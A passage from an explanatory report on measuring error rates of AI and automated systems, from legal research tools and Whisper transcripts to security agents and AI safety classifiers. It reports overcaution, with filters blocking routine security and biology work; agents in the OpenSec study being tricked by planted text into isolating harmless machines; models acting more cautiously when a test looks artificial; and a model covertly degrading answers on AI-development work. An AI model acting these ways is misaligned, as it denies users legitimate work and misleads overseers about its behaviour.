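Vendors often cannot tell what harm a mistaken block caused. Their logs record that a tool blocked a connection at 10:14, but not that the connection carried a prescription. Bitdefender stated that its error did not disrupt service. This is plausible because the tool interrupted only one script, but the company could hardly have checked every office where an update stalled. Customers know what they lost but seldom publish it. Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent, and Rogers suggested that fear of shareholder lawsuits was one reason organisations released so little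 information in November 2026.

Press reports can overstate how many people were affected. Entrepreneur reported that more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users lost their email on 12 November, but that figure looks more like the service's total number of users than a count of those affected. Some blocks are also intentional. A blog post by a Microsoft Defender employee, text/plain's *Security Software False Positives*, points out that many employers forbid certain harmless programs, and that the resulting message can look like a malware warning.

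According to the same post, vendors usually correct a false positive with a signature update, which customers' machines install automatically. Most of these corrections presumably never lead to a public report. Palo Alto Networks appears twice among these cases partly because it publishes its mistakes, and a competitor with no reported cases may publish fewer of its mistakes.

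## Controlled tests of fabrication, bias and false alarms

Vendors that block legitimate users by mistake rarely publish how many they blocked or the total number of users. Experimenters choose their own cases and know the right answers, so they can calculate an error rate, but that rate depends heavily on the cases. Researchers have found that one speech-recognition product fabricates text in about 1%, 40% or 87% of recordings, depending on the version and the audio they tested.

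### Legal research tools

Many of the lawyers caught citing invented cases had used a general chatbot. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell specialised tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, and both advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exams, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not select ones the tools had answered badly.

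The researchers scored the answers by hand. An answer was "hallucinated" if it included a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support, and "incomplete" if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with 85% of the scores in a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
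| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the table, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was hallucinated, compared with nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging about 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

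Many of the errors counted in these percentages involved real documents rather than invented cases like those in the Mata brief. Westlaw's tool sometimes described a ruling as the opposite of what the court had decided. It also stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided. In a narrow sense, that citation met LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", since the link led to a real case. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

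People still quote the results as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that such systems hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool by the time Magesh and colleagues updated their paper in June 2024, so the figures are historical.

### Transcripts of things nobody said

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on 13,140 short clips of people telling stories and describing pictures, nearly 40 hours in all. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others served as a control group. The researchers ran the clips once in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the real speech. They checked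 these passages by hand.

The researchers found invented text in the transcripts of 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker's words about a boy and an umbrella were followed by an invented passage about someone who had "killed a number of people". The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful because they contained, for example, violence or a made-up illness or relationship. Many of the others contained odd but fairly harmless errors, such as repeated phrases.

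The clips averaged only ten seconds, so an error rate of about 1% meant roughly one transcript with invented text for every 15 minutes of audio, or about 156 in each run. If the rate were the same in a half-hour medical consultation, the transcript would contain about two invented passages. The rate might be lower there, since more than half of the test audio came from people with aphasia. Their speech has longer pauses, and Whisper fabricated more often when a larger share of the clip contained no voice. The rate might also be higher, because the method missed any invention that Whisper repeated word for word in both runs.

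The pauses also help explain why other tests give much higher rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues tested the same version on another set of recordings without speech, and it wrote text for 86.9% of them. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, which slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

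Newer products have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech-recognition models wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise. A hospital that records whole consultations would probably get a rate closer to that of the first test, but the software could still invent text during silences, such as when a doctor examines a patient.

### Answers about the news

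The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In June and July, their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions. They checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, and separated fact from opinion.

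The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% (EBU and BBC), and included missing or misleading attributions as well as false ones. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers (EBU, 2025). This is the closer figure for fabrication, though it also covers outdated information. When problems of any size are counted, the share of answers affected rises to 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

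Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered the same number of questions.

The BBC had run a smaller test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's results with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU wanted to repeat the test regularly, but its latest published results are from the 2025 round, and the assistants have changed a great deal since. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and are pressing regulators to act. Their journalists are well qualified to spot errors in news, but a comparison with human-written summaries of the same stories would have made the figures easier to judge.

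### A more accurate model that fabricates more

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual test that avoids rewarding guesses by separating wrong answers from refusals. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its set of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model grades the answers, which can be correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company then calculates three figures:

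- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions not answered correctly
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists results for models available in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, was 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

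| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who loses more than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. That probably includes anyone preparing a court filing, but not someone looking for leads they will check anyway.

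The best models have improved a lot in a year. In November 2025 GPT-5, which shared the top accuracy of 39%, had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of the questions wrong. This comparison probably understates the progress, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

A very low hallucination rate can also be a bad sign. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declined almost every question it could not answer and may have been able to answer very few. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), 38.8% of the answers from each of two older models matched the facts, but one model hallucinated on 30% of the questions and the other on 59%, mainly because the first declined more often.

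A model can fabricate claims even after correctly saying it does not know something. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. The researchers read 64 answers in which a model had correctly said it did not know the thing, and in 11 of them (17%) the model then made false claims about something related.

None of these percentages predicts how often a chatbot will mislead an ordinary user. Artificial Analysis kept questions that were hard for leading models and did not let the models look anything up. Most people ask easier questions, and many products now search the web before they answer.

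### Identical résumés with different names

Court statistics on hiring software do not easily separate discrimination from differences between applicants. A matched-résumé experiment removes those differences. The researcher copies one résumé several times, changes only the name, and has the software rate or rank the copies. If the résumé does better under the name Greg than under Jamal, only the name or random variation in the model's output can explain the gap.

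*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on language models, which is now mainly of historical interest. It tested three *embedding models*, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. The test used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the statistical comparisons and names associated with women in 11.1%. These figures count small and large preferences equally, so the first does not mean that AI prefers white applicants 85% of the time, as people often report.

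Experiments with chatbots have since given different results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models rated women higher than similar men, but rated black men lower than similar white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

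Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial gaps in the opposite direction. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. Without those details, a short instruction not to discriminate had removed most of the bias.

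The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Embedding models reflect which words tend to occur together in their training text, whereas developers train chatbots further to avoid offensive or prejudiced answers, and that training may overcorrect. The task also matters, because ranking by similarity, giving a score and deciding whom to interview are different operations. Karvonen and Marks changed the result just by changing the prompt. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published study to learn which groups its own system favors, and may have to test again whenever someone rewrites the prompt.

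A matched-résumé test can also miss the kind of discrimination alleged in the Workday case, because it measures disparate treatment based on a name. Software that ignored names but marked people down for career gaps, including those caused by illness, would pass because every copy of the résumé has the same gaps.

### Facial recognition and the match threshold

Facial-recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a possible match. A false positive is a match between two different people. An error of this kind led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

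The largest study of how these errors vary by demographic group is a 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered 189 face recognition algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. With the same threshold for everyone, false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training affect the error rates. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no measurable gap between groups, so a particular product may differ greatly from the average.

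In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used to scan crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but there were so few errors that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched black people more often than people from other groups.

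In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL's test of a different system, which searches the national police database for a face in a photograph. At a low threshold, when the person was not in the database, the search returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people (9.9% of black women). The Guardian reported that police had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then lowered it again because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches were presumably wrong, but some would have been useful leads. Lowering the threshold puts more innocent people under suspicion, and a far larger share of them are black or Asian.

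### False alarms from antivirus products

Independent laboratories have long tested antivirus software for false alarms. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, runs each product on a large collection of harmless files and counts how many it flags. It also estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged file. This estimate is useful because 20 false alarms about obscure programs may cause less trouble than one about a Windows component.

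Such a test compares products fairly because it uses the same files for all of them. But it cannot include software written later, such as the new Microsoft script that Bitdefender blocked in 2025.

### AI agents that sort security alerts

Companies now want AI agents to review alerts from other security tools, close the harmless ones and pass the rest to an analyst. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested this on 100 alerts, half of them false alarms. GPT-5 classified 98% correctly, including all 50 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 96% correctly but treated four false alarms as real. Fifty false alarms are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that gets 5% of false alarms wrong would still have about an 8% chance of classifying all 50 correctly.

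The agents in another test did much worse. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They gave each agent one alert at a time, and the agent had to search the network's records for evidence before closing the alert or passing it on. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but organised the work in five different ways.

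The five designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They raised few false alarms, with one of the worst designs escalating 65 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 6%. The agents seem to have treated a failed search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to check its own work also caused errors. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong ones.

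These results do not contradict GPT-5's 98%. The models are a generation apart, and the agents in the earlier test received the relevant evidence with each alert, while those tested by Tsegai and colleagues had to find it.

They then built a system in which separate agents investigate, challenge the conclusion and make the final decision. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about a dozen harmless ones, but they had designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, which gave it an advantage. A more serious weakness is that two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that passed on every alert of those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating every AI system in the study. On most real networks, harmless visitors cause web-server errors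 all the time, so that rule would fail, and the AI systems might have more trouble too.

### Agents with the power to cut off a computer

Errors have greater consequences when an agent can act on its conclusions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of a simulated network under attack. They could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account, and had up to 15 steps to investigate and respond. Some of the emails and logs contained text planted to trick the models into acting against the wrong target. Each model was tested on 40 episodes.

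| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Barnes reports a "false positive rate" that ranges from 45% to 82.5%. This is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, not the share of harmless computers or accounts that the models blocked. Barnes regards Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most restrained model. It acted in fewer episodes, but when it acted, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. All four models identified the real attacker when they acted, so the wrong blocks were in addition to correct ones. The models took about half or more of their actions without first looking at trustworthy evidence about the target.

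This is a small study by one author, who works for an AI company, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it had 20 or 40 scenarios of the relevant kind. It had no human comparison. An experienced analyst who sees an attacker moving through a network may also isolate a few harmless computers, and could be right to do so if reconnecting them takes ten minutes. The scoring rewarded acting freely, since a model gained a full point for a correct containment and lost only half a point for a wrong one, up to a cap. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score of the four models even though it blocked something harmless in 26 of its 40 episodes.

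Cleaning up after an attack is also difficult for current agents. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised computers. The models usually found the problems an alert had already flagged, but none found and fixed every problem on any of the computers.

### Real users, stakes and base rates

Laboratory tests usually include far more attacks than a real network would have, because they need enough to measure how many a system misses. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, attacks caused 18% of the alerts, and about 95% of the alerts that their system passed on were real. If only 100 of 100,000 alerts came from attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the system would pass on 97 real alerts and nearly 1,200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the alerts it passed on would be real. The same applies to facial recognition. In a crowd of 60,000 people who are not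 on the watchlist, an error rate of one in 6,000 produces about ten false matches, and there may be nobody there whom the police are looking for.

Users can make the outcome better or worse than the tests suggest. A doctor would probably delete "Thank you for watching!" from a patient's notes, but might not notice an invented symptom. A lawyer who gets a strange answer can rephrase the question, which Magesh and colleagues generally did not do. In the résumé experiments, nobody applied for a job and no recruiter saw the scores, so the experiments cannot show how many recruiters would have followed a biased ranking.

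Companies can also limit who tests their products. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool and granted access only after Magesh and colleagues had published their first results.

Models may behave differently when a test looks artificial. While developing his simulation, Barnes noticed that the models were less likely to isolate computers or block accounts when the emails and logs lacked realistic details about their origin. If this pattern is general, an unrealistic test could make an agent look more cautious than it would be on a real network.

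## Measurements from systems in use

Hospitals, courts and security teams keep records of the cases their software handles, so researchers with access to these records can calculate what share of those cases the software gets wrong. Unlike laboratory tests, the records cover actual patients, defendants and attackers. But they contain only what someone had reason to write down, such as a bill or an arrest, which is often not quite what researchers want to measure.

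### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, and many use a score to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score at a large teaching hospital, using the scores, diagnoses, test results and costs of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients.

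The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The score did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a proxy for illness, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking it only against costs would not have revealed the disparity. But caring for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than caring for equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had worse access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

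In the best-known result, a simulation, correcting the bias raised black patients' share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patient above the cut-off with the sickest black patient below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. A better-designed score might not raise the share that far. When the researchers trained their own models, black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under the model that predicted costs and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

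The developer, which press reports identified as Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure in a test on past records. The test didn't measure how many hospitals adopted the new version or how much patients' health improved. New York's regulators wrote to Optum's parent company in October 2019 to demand action, and in 2024 a federal rule explicitly banned healthcare providers and insurers that take federal money from discriminating through such tools.

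### The COMPAS figures

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS used the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
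| Charged again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged and charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged black defendants by the 1,795 black defendants who were not charged again, which gives 45%. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the right comparison was among people with the same label. Dividing the same 805 by all 2,174 flagged black defendants gives 37%, against 41% for white defendants, so on this measure a flag was slightly more reliable for black defendants. Northpointe also argued that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations are both correct. Because the two groups had different rates of new charges, a score whose flags were similarly reliable for both could hardly have had similar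 false-positive rates as well.

In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off inconsistently, which kept too many reoffenders in the data. The overall rate of new charges should have been about 36%, not 45%. Correcting this hardly changes the false-positive rates, but it lowers the precision for both groups. Reoffending was also measured by new charges, which are not the same as new crimes, so some of the apparently correct flags may reflect policing rather than behaviour.

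People make similar errors without the software. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) showed online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants that didn't mention race. The volunteers' majority verdicts wrongly flagged 37% of black defendants and 27% of white ones, against 40% and 25% for COMPAS on the same people. Judges might do better than online volunteers, but the racial gap would probably remain if courts stopped using the score. ProPublica's data didn't show how often a judge had relied on a score to keep someone in jail.

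### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network and reviews the alerts its tools raise. *99% False Positives*, by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic (2022), is a study of such teams based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. The researchers did not count alerts, so the 99% in the title is an impression, though people sometimes cite it as a measured error rate.

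The practitioners also used "false positive" loosely. Many of the alerts they complained about were what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects its target behaviour but the behaviour is legitimate. An administrator who scans the company's own network for weaknesses can set off such an alert. To prevent it, the tool needs information about who is allowed to run scans, and a better description of what a scan looks like would not help.

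Even if the 99% figure were accurate, it would describe precision, which depends on the share of alerts that are false. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, could still be tiny. The analysts' impression is still useful evidence about their work, since they have to open the false alerts and never see the events the tool ignored. Many described checking the alerts as tedious.

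*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Limin Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million network alerts that one centre logged over four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. At one minute each, even 24,000 alerts would take 50 people an eight-hour day, so analysts can't read them all individually. The centre knew of only 11 successful attacks in that period, but many of the other alerts recorded real attempts that failed. Analysts may reasonably ignore those attempts, but a tool would still be right to block them.

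Measuring the errors of autonomous response tools also requires counting how often a tool acted and how often the customer's staff then decided it had been wrong. Vendors seldom publish these counts. AI companies have published a little more about the automatic filters on their own models.

### Codex requests sent to an older model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that a misuse classifier looks for suspicious activity and sends high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

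OpenAI's main reason was that harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning to exploit them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and had no definitive proof that the model could automate a whole attack. OpenAI also delayed giving other companies' software full access to the model, which would have let customers run it at scale.

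The safeguards initially applied mostly to whole accounts. Users whose accounts OpenAI had flagged could get the new model back by verifying their identity, so one mistaken flag could affect many harmless later requests. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. At first, only a test version of one Codex program notified users when it had switched models. Users of the other versions could have received weaker answers without knowing they had been switched, so they could not have reported a mistaken switch. One user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that were locking people out.

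### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

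Many of the blocks on harmless requests were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. It also means someone who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only harmless material.

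Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes within the margin |

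Any error rate for Fable 5's security filter depends on whether a false positive means a block Anthropic did not intend or a block on legitimate work. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. This is legitimate work that many security professionals do for a living. A tester would count such a block as a false positive, but Anthropic would not.

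### Why 5% of sessions is not a false-positive rate

At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered "in less than 5% of sessions" on average. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera, who co-founded a security company, described this as "a roughly 5% false positive rate". Anthropic had not reported a false positive rate. Its figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it is a percentage of all sessions rather than of harmless ones.

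In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions, 400 (4%) include a fallback. If ten sessions were attempts at misuse and the filter caught them all, it wrongly interrupted 390 of 9,990 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 3.9%. This is close to the 4% fallback rate because misuse is so rare in this example. If 200 of the 400 were attempts at misuse, the false-positive rate would be only about 2%. The filter's precision would differ far more, at 2.5% in the first case and 50% in the second, and Anthropic's figure is compatible with both cases.

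A session can also contain many requests. If these sessions averaged 20 requests and each fallback affected one request, the filter would have interrupted 400 of 200,000 requests, or 0.2%. This sounds much better than 4%, although users would have had the same experience.

For security professionals, the fact that the figure is an average matters more than either of these. If 200 of the 10,000 sessions involved security work and the filter interrupted 150 of them, a 4% overall rate would mean that it interrupted 75% of security sessions and under 3% of the rest. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* also says that security teams are not a representative sample of sessions. The figure also rested on what Anthropic called early data, published on launch day. That data presumably came mostly from early-access customers, who may have used the model differently from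 the public.

Anthropic could probably calculate better figures. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. Reviewers could judge how many requests in a random sample of fallbacks were harmless, and report the results separately for programmers, biologists and security teams.

### Complaints from users

Security researchers found Fable's filter broader than they had expected. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, relays complaints gathered by the news site TechCrunch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force said Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded, though writing secure code is ordinary good practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals,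 told CSO, a trade publication, that the filter had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics.

Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign, so these blocks were false positives even under the company's narrower definition. The complaints show that experienced people doing normal work were blocked, but not how often, because people who got an ordinary answer had no reason to post about it.

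The biology filter caught even simpler requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question later received a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

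Goldman's article is mainly about another restriction. When Fable 5 detected work on building advanced AI models, it deliberately gave weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, which did little to reassure AI researchers, the people most likely to be affected. After a day of angry reactions, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. A hidden restriction is also worse for measurement than a visible one, because users cannot tell a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary bad one.

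### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic's case is strongest for biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that legitimate research can be hard to distinguish from such work. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company admits that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A student whose question about proteins goes to Opus 4.8 instead loses very little, while a single successful weapons programme could kill a great many people. If the company is right about what the model can do, even a filter with very low precision could be worth having for a while.

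The argument is weaker for routine security work, because blocking it also hinders defence. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its filter, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities the Amazon team had found with Fable 5, and that the work was only routine defence. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. The model returned on 1 July.

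Luta Security, a consultancy, objected that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense". The criticism is fair, because by Anthropic's account the newly blocked requests gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic may have had little choice if it wanted the controls lifted. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, so the harm was mostly delay and annoyance, but attackers could use those models too.

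### The filters after the summer

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 7 August. It rewrote the rules that define which topics to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model handles the request, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model. The company said Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional drug development.

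The percentage fall in false positives may differ from the 85% fall in fallbacks, because some fallbacks are on requests that Anthropic still wants to block. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 100 of them on such requests. If the new filter catches all 100 and the total falls to 150, false positives have dropped from 900 to 50, a 94% fall. But a filter that triggered on fewer requests of every kind could also reduce fallbacks by 85%, and it would miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a rate.

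Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for a company that sells controls for AI agents, describes the 60% both as a fall in interventions and as a fall in false positives. If both are right and cover the same sessions, either nearly all the earlier interventions were false positives or correct interventions fell by a similar share. Some of the fall probably came from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

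Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%. The filters may therefore have kept the model from completing about five tasks in every hundred, although chance could account for part of the gap, and the test may contain more security work than most programmers do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor model still reroutes many cybersecurity and biology queries, and teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards.

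OpenAI tightened its filters in the same week that Anthropic loosened its own. OpenAI's September safeguards for GPT-6 Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, according to a company statement that Kelly quotes. For companies that run the model through their own software, a paused task stops. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the company may temporarily limit a customer's access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it again expects only a small portion of traffic to be affected. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database and a chatbot that answers one question with an older model would each count as one intervention, though the stopped agent could cause much more disruption.

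## Incident databases, surveys and the step from cases to risk

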